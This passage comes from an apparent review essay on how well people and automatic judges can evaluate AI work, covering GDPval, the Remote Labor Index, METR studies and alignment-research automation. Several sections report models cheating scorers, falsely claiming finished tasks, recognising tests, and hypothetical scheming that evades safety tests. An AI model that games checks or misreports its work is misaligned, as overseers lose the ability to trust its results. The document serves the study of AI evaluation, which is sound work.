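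- Playing the program's own recommended move should change it very little.

Leela's evaluations were mostly consistent. Swapping sides changed the evaluation by more than 0.25 in only about 0.01% of 400,000 positions. Rotating or reflecting the board changed it by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 artificial positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move was played, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

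When two ratings that should be equal differ by d, at least one is wrong by d/2 or more. Suppose Leela rates a position at 0.6 and an equivalent one at −0.2. Both positions have the same true value. If that value is 0.2, each rating is wrong by 0.4, and any other true value makes one of the errors larger.

A program could pass all four tests and still be useless, for example by rating every chess position at exactly 0, so consistency alone is a bad training target. Whether the tests find failures also depends on how thoroughly people search. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they generated new positions from the most inconsistent ones found so far instead of choosing positions at random. Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions before rating each board reduced the failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, but did not eliminate them.

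Legal decisions are closer to the work for which people lack measures. Nobody can find out whether a jailed suspect would have committed another crime, so some bail decisions can never be checked. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect with a longer criminal record, which is good evidence of a fault. But passing this test wouldn't show that a model's decisions are just, because a model could always treat longer records more harshly and still be unjust to everyone.

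### What an imperfect verifier costs

Where nobody can build an exact measure, developers often settle for a verifier that is right more often than not, such as a language model that grades answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) works out what is lost by doing this in best-of-N, a common procedure in which a system produces N answers, the verifier scores them, and the user takes the one with the highest score.

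When a verifier is used to choose among a system's outputs, the average gain in true quality equals the gain a perfect verifier would give multiplied by ρ, the verifier's correlation with true quality. Suppose a system drafts plans for a city's bus network, and their true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten random plans lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing with a perfect verifier would give a plan worth about 75.4 points. A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 gives half that gain, so the chosen plan is worth about 67.7 points on average.

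For the proof, we can split each plan's quality into a part that the score predicts, which is ρ times the score, and a remainder unrelated to the score. Choosing the top score favours the first part but not the remainder, which averages zero.

| Correlation with true quality | True quality, best of 10 | True quality, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4 | 92.4 |
| 0.5 | 67.7 | 76.2 |
| 0.1 | 61.5 | 63.2 |
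| 0 | 60 | 60 |

If the verifier's scores have the same average and spread as true quality, the winning plan's score in every row will be about 75.4 with ten drafts and 92.4 with a thousand. With a correlation of 0.5, that score overstates the plan's quality by 7.7 points after ten drafts and by 16.2 after a thousand. Searching more drafts produces better plans but also increases the overstatement. This verifier would need about 570 drafts to match a perfect verifier choosing from ten.

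The calculation assumes that:

- quality and scores follow bell curves
- the drafts are independent of one another
- the correlation is as strong among the best-scoring drafts as among ordinary ones
- the drafts are not tailored to please the verifier

An evaluator who knew the correlation between a verifier's scores and the true quality of plans could discount the scores accordingly. But she could estimate that correlation only by comparing scores with true quality on a sample of plans, so using even an imperfect verifier requires some ground truth.

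Reddy M and Karmakar found that the formula failed outside these assumptions, in both directions. In a miniature programming world where running a program reveals how good it is, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect verifier's value when choosing from 4,096 candidates. In an even smaller world, choosing with a crude verifier improved results up to about 512 candidates, after which adding more made them worse. On real code, language models' judgments had a correlation of only about 0.12 with test results, but the models achieved 74% of a perfect verifier's value when choosing from 32 candidates. Their scores were bunched together, which lowers the correlation, but they still tended to rank good programs at the top.

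A system that produces many attempts and keeps the most impressive will accidentally collect attempts that the judge overrates, even if nobody is dishonest. When Reddy M and Karmakar asked a model to write subtly faulty code that would fool the judge, most of its code was correct. When they instead searched 32 ordinary attempts at each problem for the one the judge overrated most, the average overrating was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

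They also tried running some of the programs and retraining the verifier on the results. In one experiment, a model trained against a fixed verifier got ever higher scores while the share of its code that worked fell by 90%. When the verifier kept learning from real results on a tenth of the output, the model's code did six times as well as under the fixed one. This is encouraging for fields where the truth is hard but possible to establish, because a small number of true results may help a lot. But the experiments were small, and all of them used programs, which are easy to check.

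### Where building could work

The examples share some requirements. Each needs many separate cases in which someone eventually observes the true answer. Someone must have a reason to collect those answers, as crystallographers did, or the money to do so. People must be able to state the question precisely and check that it is the right one. The answers must also stay hidden, which is easier if new ones keep arriving. CASP uses new structures in every round and bars its assessors from competing in the parts they judge. SWE-bench Verified used the same 500 public problems throughout.

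Several unmeasured fields could probably meet these requirements. Medical advice has millions of cases with outcomes, although doctors often learn the outcomes late and record them badly. In chemistry, much of the data exists but belongs to companies, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's guide. The biologist Erika DeBenedictis, whom the guide cites, would add the requirement that organisers can generate new data on demand, so that they can replace a test once systems have learned it.

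The measures people cite as evidence that new ones can be built are a selected sample, because only successful attempts become examples. IBM and its partners never found a practical measure for cancer advice, so Watson is not among the examples people cite as reasons for optimism.

Measures have kept up with AI in some fields but not in others. In mathematics, measures of correctness have kept up because AI systems now write formal proofs as well as finding them. In software, measures have fallen behind. Models exhausted a carefully screened benchmark within two years, while its faults went unnoticed. For RNA and immune complexes, the measures are ahead of the AI systems. For much of the remaining work, such as deciding which safety research to trust, researchers have imperfect verifiers and little ground truth to test them against. A pension reform happens only once, so no amount of funding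 could provide a comparison case.

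## Tests on work that was not chosen for easy scoring

Researchers can choose tasks for a reason unrelated to scoring, such as how much people pay for them, and then see how well anyone can judge an AI's results. Adding more easily scored tasks would not correct the selection bias, just as a pollster who has interviewed only people with landlines can't fix her sample by calling more landlines.

If people can generally tell good AI output from bad, then on tasks that were not chosen for easy scoring, qualified graders should mostly agree and quick automatic scores should be close to careful human ones, even as the systems improve. If the record makes measurement look reliable only because of which problems it includes, graders should often disagree on these tasks, and quick scores should drift away from careful ones.

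No such test removes selection completely, because researchers must be able to grade the work somehow. But a better sampling rule can weaken the preference for scorable tasks, which makes the results stronger evidence.

### Occupations chosen by their wages

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages, usually five, among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager must prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list. In another, the supervisor of a private investigation firm must combine two field reports on an insurance claim.

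The graders work in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. Each grader reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader rated its work at least as good as the expert's. OpenAI's main results come from the 220 tasks it has published.

Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues count a pair as agreeing fully if both graders make the same choice, and as half agreeing if only one declares a tie. Two graders who flipped coins would agree 50% of the time. Two who were each right 82% of the time, and made independent mistakes, would agree about 70% of the time. The reviewing committees in Leike's NeurIPS example agreed 77% of the time. So professionals detect real differences in quality in work that has no answer key, but either a single verdict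 is often wrong or the question has no right answer.

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from an expert's. Close comparisons are hard to judge in any field, so this doesn't show that people lose the ability to judge as models improve. If people can recognise work better than their own, agreement should fall as a model approaches the human standard and rise again once the model clearly exceeds it. The published agreement figures come from models that had not yet exceeded it, the best of which, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

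By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. If graders agree more about models at this level than they did about Claude Opus 4.1, that would be some evidence for the optimistic reading.

Some of the graders' preferences were about appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points when the researchers told it to check its work thoroughly, especially the formatting of its files. The graders may also have guessed which work came from a machine, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes named itself. GDPval's scores also reflect only an expert's opinion of the quote, since nobody sent it to a customer to see whether she would buy.

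Checking also took a long time. On the public tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the expert and won 39% of its comparisons. Suppose the expert lets GPT-5 try once, reviews the result, and does the job herself in the other 61% of cases. She spends about 4.5 minutes waiting, 109 reviewing and, on average, 0.61 × 404 = 246 redoing the work. That totals 360 minutes instead of 404, so she works only 1.12 times as fast as before. Evaluation was still easier than generation, consistent with Leike's principle, but it took about a quarter as long, whereas reviewing a NeurIPS paper takes about 1% as long as writing it. The calculation also leaves out the harm from any disastrous mistake she fails to notice.

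### Projects that freelancers had already sold

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses real transactions. Its 240 projects are samples of past work bought from freelancers, mostly on the website Upwork, and include product animations for a set of earbuds and a new arrangement of a song. The projects took professionals an average of 29 hours, about four times as long as a GDPval task, and had an average price of $633.

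Each AI system received the original brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, completed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores as 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates this update to July 2026 and gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%. Some of the rise probably comes from better conditions, since early agents had an hour per project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more software and a second agent to criticise their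 drafts.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Highest-earning digital occupations in nine sectors | Past projects, mostly from Upwork |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Graders | Experts in the same occupation | Three trained evaluators |
| Average time for one grading | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| Agreement between graders | 71% | 94% |
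| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The 94% agreement is weak evidence that people can judge this work, because nearly all of it was bad. Two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Because a few wrong verdicts could distort the results, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass. They also re-examined 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had failed by mistake. The evaluators were good at spotting failures, which were often glaring, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. There were too few successes to show how well they would recognise good work.

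Evaluators agreed less on a harder task, comparing two AI systems' attempts at the same project. They chose the same one of three verdicts 57% of the time, against 33% by chance. Most disagreements were between a preference and a tie, and opposite verdicts were rare. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the main score to fall as the work improves, but think more experienced evaluators and more time could make up for it.

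### An automatic judge that stopped working

Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the machine's. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until it passed about 3% of the projects by four older models, as human graders had, and then ran it on two newer models.

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
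|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it overstated the new models' scores by a factor of two to three. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. A client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shapes. Current agents are bad at operating such programs, so the judge shared this weakness with the systems it was judging.

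This is the best evidence in the section for the sceptical reading, because it tests whether a measure that works on weak systems still works on better ones. CASP's protein score kept working up to and including AlphaFold 2. The AI judge failed on the next models it was used on, which were still far below professional level. The result would probably hold in a larger sample, since the gap was similar for both models and persisted under reasonable changes to the judge's settings. It counts more against automatic judges than against human ones, whose verdicts exposed the error.

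GDPval's automatic grader showed a milder version of the problem. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. It did worst on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour answers like their own.

### The selection that remains

Both benchmarks still excluded some work that is hard to score, though they were meant to avoid this. The Remote Labor Index started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and kept 43. It dropped work that needs conversation with a client or a team, and it required that evaluators be able to judge the result on the spot. That ruled out search-engine optimisation, for example, because a website takes time to climb the rankings. Brand and Burnham point out that the results also had to be easy to look at or listen to, which explains why so many projects are design,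 video and audio.

The researchers also left out most content writing because AI systems could already do much of it, so the scores understate how much freelance work AI can do.

GDPval leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on confidential data, unwritten know-how or discussion between people. Its tasks also come with everything the worker needs, whereas real clients often don't know exactly what they want and an employee has to find out. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse.

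The benchmarks therefore show that people can judge a wider range of work than games and proteins, if a stranger can assess the finished product within an hour or two. They provide little evidence about whether people can judge a strategy that takes five years to succeed or fail. Most of the systems were also worse than the professionals they were competing with, while the dispute is about evaluating systems that are better than professionals.

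### Tests and maintainers

Another way to check the record is to keep the same tasks but score them differently. Software has automatic tests, but the people who run a project, called maintainers, decide whether to accept new code. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has compared test results with maintainers' decisions.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covered 18 real tasks from two large public software projects. Agents often wrote code that did what it was supposed to but couldn't be used without further work. METR staff read each submission and looked for missing functions, thin tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and other quality problems. The sample was small, though, and the staff were judging other people's projects.

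For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose faulty tests OpenAI later exposed. They reviewed 296 fixes that five AI models had written for 95 problems, along with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each fix.

The maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes that had previously been accepted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the automatic ones after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. Roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

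Some rejections were about style, but in others the maintainers found that the code broke something else or didn't solve the problem, which the tests had missed. METR also looked for the opposite error, valid fixes that the tests had rejected, and found it in only one of 27 problems. That rate is much lower than in OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on problems that models often failed, but 27 problems are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

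Both sides can use this result. Software is one of the easiest kinds of work to score automatically, yet the automatic score was far too high, which suggests that a clear score can overstate success even in a favourable field. But people who knew the code could identify what was wrong, although their inconsistency limits how precisely anyone can measure the gap. The models also had one attempt each, while human programmers usually get comments and try again, so some of the rejected fixes might have needed only another round.

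The claim that evaluation keeps pace depends more on whether the gap is growing than on its size. METR found that models were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The 24-point gap is well supported for these three projects, but the data can't show whether it is widening.

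### Eleven hours or 270

METR is best known for its time horizons, which summarise a model's ability as the length of task it can finish with 50% success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If a model completes half of the tasks that take people two hours, and fewer of the longer ones, its horizon is two hours. Most of the tasks involve software and have automatic scorers, so progress in this field looks cleanly measurable.

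In June 2026, METR published an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of work) to more than 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it gets the scorer to record a success without doing the task as intended.

A small change in scoring can have this effect because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Take an invented model that passes 90% of one-hour tasks and five points fewer each time the length doubles. It reaches 50% after eight doublings, at 256 hours. Now suppose that 20 of those points, at every length, came from cheating. If METR counted cheating as failure, the model would pass 70% of one-hour tasks and reach 50% after only four doublings, at 16 hours. (METR fits a curve rather than a straight line, but a shallow curve behaves in much the same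 way.)

METR did not consider its June figures robust. It had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours, so the 270-hour figure is partly an artefact of extrapolating beyond those tasks. The lower figure is within the reliable range, but it depends on METR having found all the cheating.

This result favours the sceptics more than the others do, because it comes from a field that both sides thought could be measured. Each run got a clear score, but people still had to decide which scores to believe. A few doubtful runs mattered less for earlier models, whose horizons were shorter. A range that spans a factor of 24 is of little use to anyone who needs to know what the model can do, though optimists can fairly credit METR with catching the cheating and publishing the whole range.

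The method also fails on freelance work, because it assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as human time rose, and if anything increased slightly. Models finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A measure that suited software tasks therefore gave no meaningful number for work that researchers had sampled differently.

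### Papers judged by the people who knew the answers

Open-ended research is harder to score than any of this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, so the agents couldn't have copied the answers. The papers' original authors judged the agents' work and rejected both results, although the agents had done all of the engineering. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

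The people who wrote a paper are about the best judges available, since they have spent months on the question, but they may favour the approach they chose. Two cases are also very few. Even if these agents could produce an acceptable paper half the time, they would fail twice in a row one time in four.

The judges in the study could tell that the research was inadequate, which fits the optimistic reading. But they knew more than the agents did, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the agents knew more than the judges. It also needed a question whose answer some people knew but nobody had published, and few such questions exist. Nobody knows the answers in the research that developers would most like to hand over to AI, including much of alignment research.

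### Fields ranked by their checks

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank the checks available in different fields. They ask whether passing a check means the claim is true, and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
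| II | Tests that a computer can run | Coding agents |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Robotic laboratories |
| IV | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | Learned reward or other proxy | Agents that rerun their own experiments |
| VI | Judgement of a human expert | People working with AI |
| VII | Agreement between AI agents, or their logs | Teams of agents |
| VIII | The model's own judgement | AI systems that grade AI output |

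All four fields in the record of superhuman systems would fall in the top three tiers. GDPval's graders belong in the sixth, and the Center for AI Safety's automatic judge in the eighth. Ding and colleagues conclude that research agents are spread "almost exactly opposite to where verification is strong", with much of the work in the bottom four tiers. If so, much of the current effort is in areas where verification is weaker than in the fields that produced the record.

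The ranking rests on argument, since nobody has tested how often people reach the right verdict in each tier. Some placements are debatable. Ding and colleagues put learned rewards above human experts, although they warn that a learned reward is a model that a system can exploit. Selection also affects their claim about where research agents cluster, because they concentrated on computing and AI research, which they chose because outsiders can inspect the code there.

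The survey also examined what 24 working systems had made public. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any way of checking that a finding was new. Nine systems were claimed to run the whole research cycle themselves. An outside measurement confirmed the results during the cycle in only one of the nine, a system that predates language models. The percentages are rough, since a single system changes them by about four points. A second person who repeated the classification also agreed less often about autonomy and novelty than about whether code was available, so even this survey was less reliable on the questions that were harder to judge.

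Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reach a similar ordering from a much larger collection of 1,250 papers on self-improving systems. They report that these systems improve most where the check is strongest, and that training a model on its own output works for code and mathematics but degrades where nobody can check the answers. This supports Wei's claim that AI improves fastest at verifiable tasks. The evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests, because one person classified them and about three-quarters appeared in 2026, too recently for others to have tested them.

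Ding and colleagues add that the tiers apply to individual claims, so one system can make claims in several tiers. An astronomy agent's choice of where to point a telescope gets a physical check when the observation comes back. Its interpretation of the light may get no such check, yet readers may trust it because the observation succeeded. Similarly, a computer could confirm that the code from Kirgis's agents ran, but it took the researchers who wrote the original papers to see that the research wasn't good enough.

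## Questions of value and strategy

The researchers who rejected the AI agents' papers already knew what a good answer looked like, but in much of politics, business and AI safety nobody knows this in advance, and often nobody finds out afterwards. An independent judge can be missing for three reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

| Why there is no judge | Example | What would help |
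|---|---|---|
| People disagree about what counts as good | A pension reform | An agreed way to weigh people's interests against each other |
| The outcome comes once, late, or without a view of the alternative | A business or military strategy | Many similar decisions, some of them made by lot |
| The test is too dangerous to run | Whether a powerful AI system would misbehave if it could | A safe test that predicts the result of the dangerous one |

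A single decision can have more than one of these problems. A pension reform happens once in each country, and people would still argue about it even if a country could repeat it a thousand times.

### When people want different things

Suppose a government has to fill a gap in its pension fund. It can raise the pension age by two years or raise workers' contributions, and everyone accepts that either option would bring in the same amount. A 30-year-old office worker would rather retire later. A 62-year-old builder with a bad back would rather pay higher contributions, since he will only pay them for a few years. Neither is mistaken about the facts, so no later measurement could prove one of them wrong.

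An evaluator who has to score an AI system's recommendation anyway can ask a panel to rate it. For example, people under 40 might give a higher pension age 8 out of 10 and higher contributions 4, while people over 55 might give them 3 and 6.

| Panel of ten | Higher pension age | Higher contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 younger people, 4 older | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 3 younger people, 7 older | 4.5 | 5.4 |

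The same recommendation wins with one panel and loses with the other. Inviting 10,000 people in the same proportions would reduce random error but not change the averages.

A panel matched to the population seems a fair judge when its members understand the options, because in a democracy the people affected are supposed to decide. This argument is less convincing when the system under test also explains the options to the panel, because the system could then raise its score by changing the panel's mind instead of improving its advice. AI models have already shifted opinions on British policy further than champion debaters did.

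Evaluators can also write a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer contains. A rubric for pension advice might give one point each for estimating the cost, describing the effect on poor pensioners, checking that the change is legal and considering an alternative. A system that recommends a higher pension age can score four out of four, and so can one that recommends against it. The rubric separates careful advice from careless advice, but it can't show which of two careful recommendations is better.

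Ratings of moral advice have a similar limit. In 2025 Danica Dillion and her colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in *The New York Times* as The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. By that measure GPT-4o did better than a renowned expert, which comes close to the sense in which AlphaGo is superhuman. But the raters had no independent way to check whether the advice was correct. They reported their impressions, which tone and length can affect as well as sound judgement.

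The people who wrote in with the dilemmas could add some evidence by saying a year later whether they were glad they had taken the advice. Their answers would still be a proxy for whether the advice was right, because someone who feels relieved that she kept a family secret may have wronged her sister by keeping it.

Training on ratings may also average out scientific taste, the sense of which problems are worth working on. In IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the transcript of a conversation with Hassabis, the director of the Indian Institute of Science, Govindan Rangarajan, says that reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to make a model revert to the mean. He suggests that a model might instead learn as the apprentice of one master scientist, and imagines a Terence Tao School of AI systems alongside a Demis Hassabis School. This might preserve distinctive judgement, but somebody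 would still have to choose between the schools.

### When the outcome comes once

People often agree on what a strategy is for, such as winning a war or making a profit, but find it much harder to learn from the result. Suppose an adviser's business strategies succeed 60% of the time, while choosing by coin toss would succeed 50% of the time. An evaluator would need to see about 150 of the adviser's strategies to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart with a standard statistical test. If each strategy takes five years to play out and the firm follows one at a time, that would take 750 years, whereas a Go program can play 150 games in an afternoon.

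The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sees the same obstacle to training AI systems on strategy. He notes that profit is a good measure of a business plan, but the results arrive late and there are few of them to learn from.

Strategy against other people can be measured when the contest has a definite end and players can repeat it. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make promises they are free to break, and move armies around a map of Europe. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league, negotiating in English. It scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. Scores depended only on the position on the board, so nobody had to judge Cicero's messages or plans.

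Cicero's league score showed that it played Diplomacy well, but not which abilities were responsible. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran about two dozen more games and found that Cicero won mainly through tactics. It was still weak at persuasion and deception, the skills that had first interested AI researchers in Diplomacy. The score was therefore much weaker evidence of diplomatic skill than of skill at the game. A foreign ministry's work also differs from the game because it happens only once and has no fixed end.

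Forecasting tournaments are closer to real strategy, because the questions are about actual events. Competitors give each event a probability, which the organisers score once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

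Scoring forecasts over many questions is a fair test of skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and on average they did worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend would continue. In later tournaments he and his colleagues found a small group who forecast consistently well. These results show that some people are better than others at predicting what will happen. Tournament organisers also choose questions that will have a clear answer fairly soon, so this is another record of problems selected because someone could score them.

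A strategist needs a different kind of forecast, one of what would happen under each of her options. Suppose a firm can afford to enter only one of two countries, and two advisers estimate its chance of making a profit in each.

| Adviser | Chance of profit in Brazil | Chance of profit in Poland | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 40% | Brazil |
| Ben | 70% | 90% | Poland |

The firm enters Brazil and makes a profit. Ana and Ben both score 0.09, although they gave opposite advice. They disagreed only about Poland, which the firm did not enter, so their forecasts for Poland have no outcome to be scored against. A recommendation depends on the difference between two forecasts, but only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored.

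The forecasts that do get scored are also a selected sample. A firm tends to enter a country when conditions look good, so a forecast of "70% if you enter" is mostly tested in favourable years. An adviser who ignored the economy altogether could therefore look well calibrated.

A retailer with 200 shops can get around this by cutting prices in 100 of them, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest. A general deciding whether to attack now or wait for reinforcements can't run such a comparison. If she attacks and wins, nobody learns whether waiting would have won with fewer deaths. Economic policy usually combines her problem with the pension panel's, which helps explain why Leike doubted in 2023 that anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good.

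Hassabis said at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026 that current AI systems are bad at long-term planning, and Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that he made a similar point at a summit in New Delhi the next day. He is probably right about today's systems. But if an AI system became better than people at planning 20 years ahead, evaluators would have great difficulty noticing.

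### When the test is too dangerous to run

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an AI system would steal if it controlled the bank's payments and believed that nobody would catch it. The direct test is to give the system control of the payments and watch, but if the system does steal, the bank loses its money. If a system could do far more damage than that, nobody could responsibly run the test even once.

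Developers therefore use proxies. They can build a fake bank and see whether the system steals from it, train a small model to misbehave and study the signs, or look for dishonesty in a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how well these results predict what the system would do with a real bank. The system may behave well in the fake one because it has noticed that the money isn't real. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic found training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. After removing the data, the company found the model both less aware of being tested and less misaligned, so he thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in test results.

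Combining several proxies is harder than it looks. Suppose a developer thinks a new system is equally likely to be honest or scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Ten research papers each report a test that an honest system passes 90% of the time and a scheming one 30% of the time, and the new system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, each pass triples the odds that the system is honest, so ten passes raise them to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to 1.

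Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how such systems work, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes as easily as an honest one. The odds that the system is honest are then only about 10 to 1, which leaves a 9% chance that it is scheming. A hundred more papers that relied on the same theory would barely change this.

These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues name combining overlapping evidence as one of two particularly important tasks in assessing a system's safety where human judgement is unreliable. Even if every paper in such a collection were correct given its assumptions, the overall assessment could be badly wrong. They point out that using AI systems to do the research would make the overlap worse, because copies of one model share the same training and blind spots. Overlaps are also harder to spot in a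 large volume of work.

### Three kinds of research

People who hope to hand alignment research over to AI systems need to know how much of it lacks a judge. Carlsmith's answer begins by sorting research according to how people check it:

- **"Number go up" research** aims to improve a clear measurement. Much of the work on making AI more capable is of this kind, such as getting a model to predict internet text more accurately.
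- **Normal science** needs more judgement, because people have to decide whether an experiment was informative or a hypothesis fits the data. But the data push back against bad ideas, and in mathematics people have well-established ways to check a proof.
- **Conceptual research** has neither of these checks at the time when people need to evaluate it, so they have to think about it and argue. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, predicting the distant future and some political debate.

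The categories classify work by how it can be checked, regardless of how much skill it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual achievement, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Carlsmith says alignment research falls into all three categories. Reducing how often a model flatters its users is a matter of improving a metric. Finding that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways is normal science. Working out how a future system might escape control, or what argument would justify releasing it, is mostly conceptual. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging normal science but a pretty weak one on conceptual questions, where disagreements last a very long time.

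He does not think this rules out automation. Developers only have to recognise work as good as that of the best human experts, which is easier than recognising the truth. Philosophers disagree about free will but mostly agree on whether a paper about it is good. He also thinks AI systems are already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

People can judge work by its source as well as its content. A detective believes a suspect's alibi partly because it's detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. If the suspect were far cleverer than any human, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reviewer may be able to find a colleague's honest mistakes but not a bug he has deliberately hidden. She relies on knowing that he probably isn't trying to deceive her, and she may not know this about an AI system.

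Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical part of alignment research first, since people can check it, and then using the automated labour to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training and see whether physicists from other fields can recover them by questioning the model. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help lets readers find them. For predictions, they could train a model only on data up to some past date and ask it what happened next.

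Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful about the first step. Even a task that seems measurable, such as searching a model for bad behaviour, requires many decisions about what to look for, how to set up each situation and which results to report. If an AI system makes those decisions, flawed judgement can affect work that looks entirely empirical.

They also expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to catch than a person's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Other errors may be too strange for reviewers to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake.

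Current models already give misleading accounts of tasks whose results are easy to check. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Because the tasks were impossible, the developers knew that any claim of success was false. They will seldom be able to judge an argument about a future system's safety so easily.

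### Automated researchers with a target to hit

The most impressive evidence of automation so far comes from the part of alignment research where people can measure results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including flattery, deception and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its safety rules.

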